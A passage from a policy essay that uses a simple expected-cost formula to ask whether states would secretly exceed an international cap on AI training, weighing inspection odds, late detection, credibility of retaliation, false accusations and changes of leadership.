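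The random visits that A and B agreed on would have a 27% chance of finding a model hidden at one of A's 20 declared sites within three months, which is just enough. At an undeclared site the chance is close to zero, unless chip records or a whistleblower reveal the model. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on whether B can count A's chips.

The formula leaves out a good deal, and most of it makes cheating more attractive.

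If the secret model were worth 50 to A, no inspections would be enough, because *d* would have to be 125%. A government that believes "whoever wins SI wins" may put the gain that high. It may also expect that nobody will be able to impose the loss once it has won.

*Late discovery.* The penalty has to come before the violator benefits from breaking the agreement. A large cluster can finish a forbidden training run within days, but inspectors may need months to find the result.

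B's main threat is to exceed the cap too, which would endanger B as well as A. If A thinks there is only an even chance that B would carry out this threat, the expected loss falls to 20 and the detection rate has to exceed 50%.

An honest state may also be falsely accused and punished. If that happens with probability *f*, its expected loss is *f* × *L*, and the condition for compliance becomes *G* < (*d* − *f*) × *L*. With a 10% chance of a false accusation, the detection rate has to exceed 35%. Looser standards of proof raise both the detection rate and the false accusation rate, and may leave A no better off for complying.

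A may cheat out of fear that B is already cheating, even if A would prefer that neither did. Inspections help by showing each side that the other is complying. A formula with only one cheater leaves this out.

The formula treats a state as a single actor, but the company that trains the forbidden model takes the profit while its government takes the penalty. The government may not even have known about the training run. Leaders also change. Trump has two years left in office, and a president who benefits from a breach could leave a successor to face the retaliation.

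Officials can also drop a commitment without anyone cheating. The United States and China held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A ratified treaty is harder to drop, but the incident channel that the two leaders agreed on in September is not a treaty.
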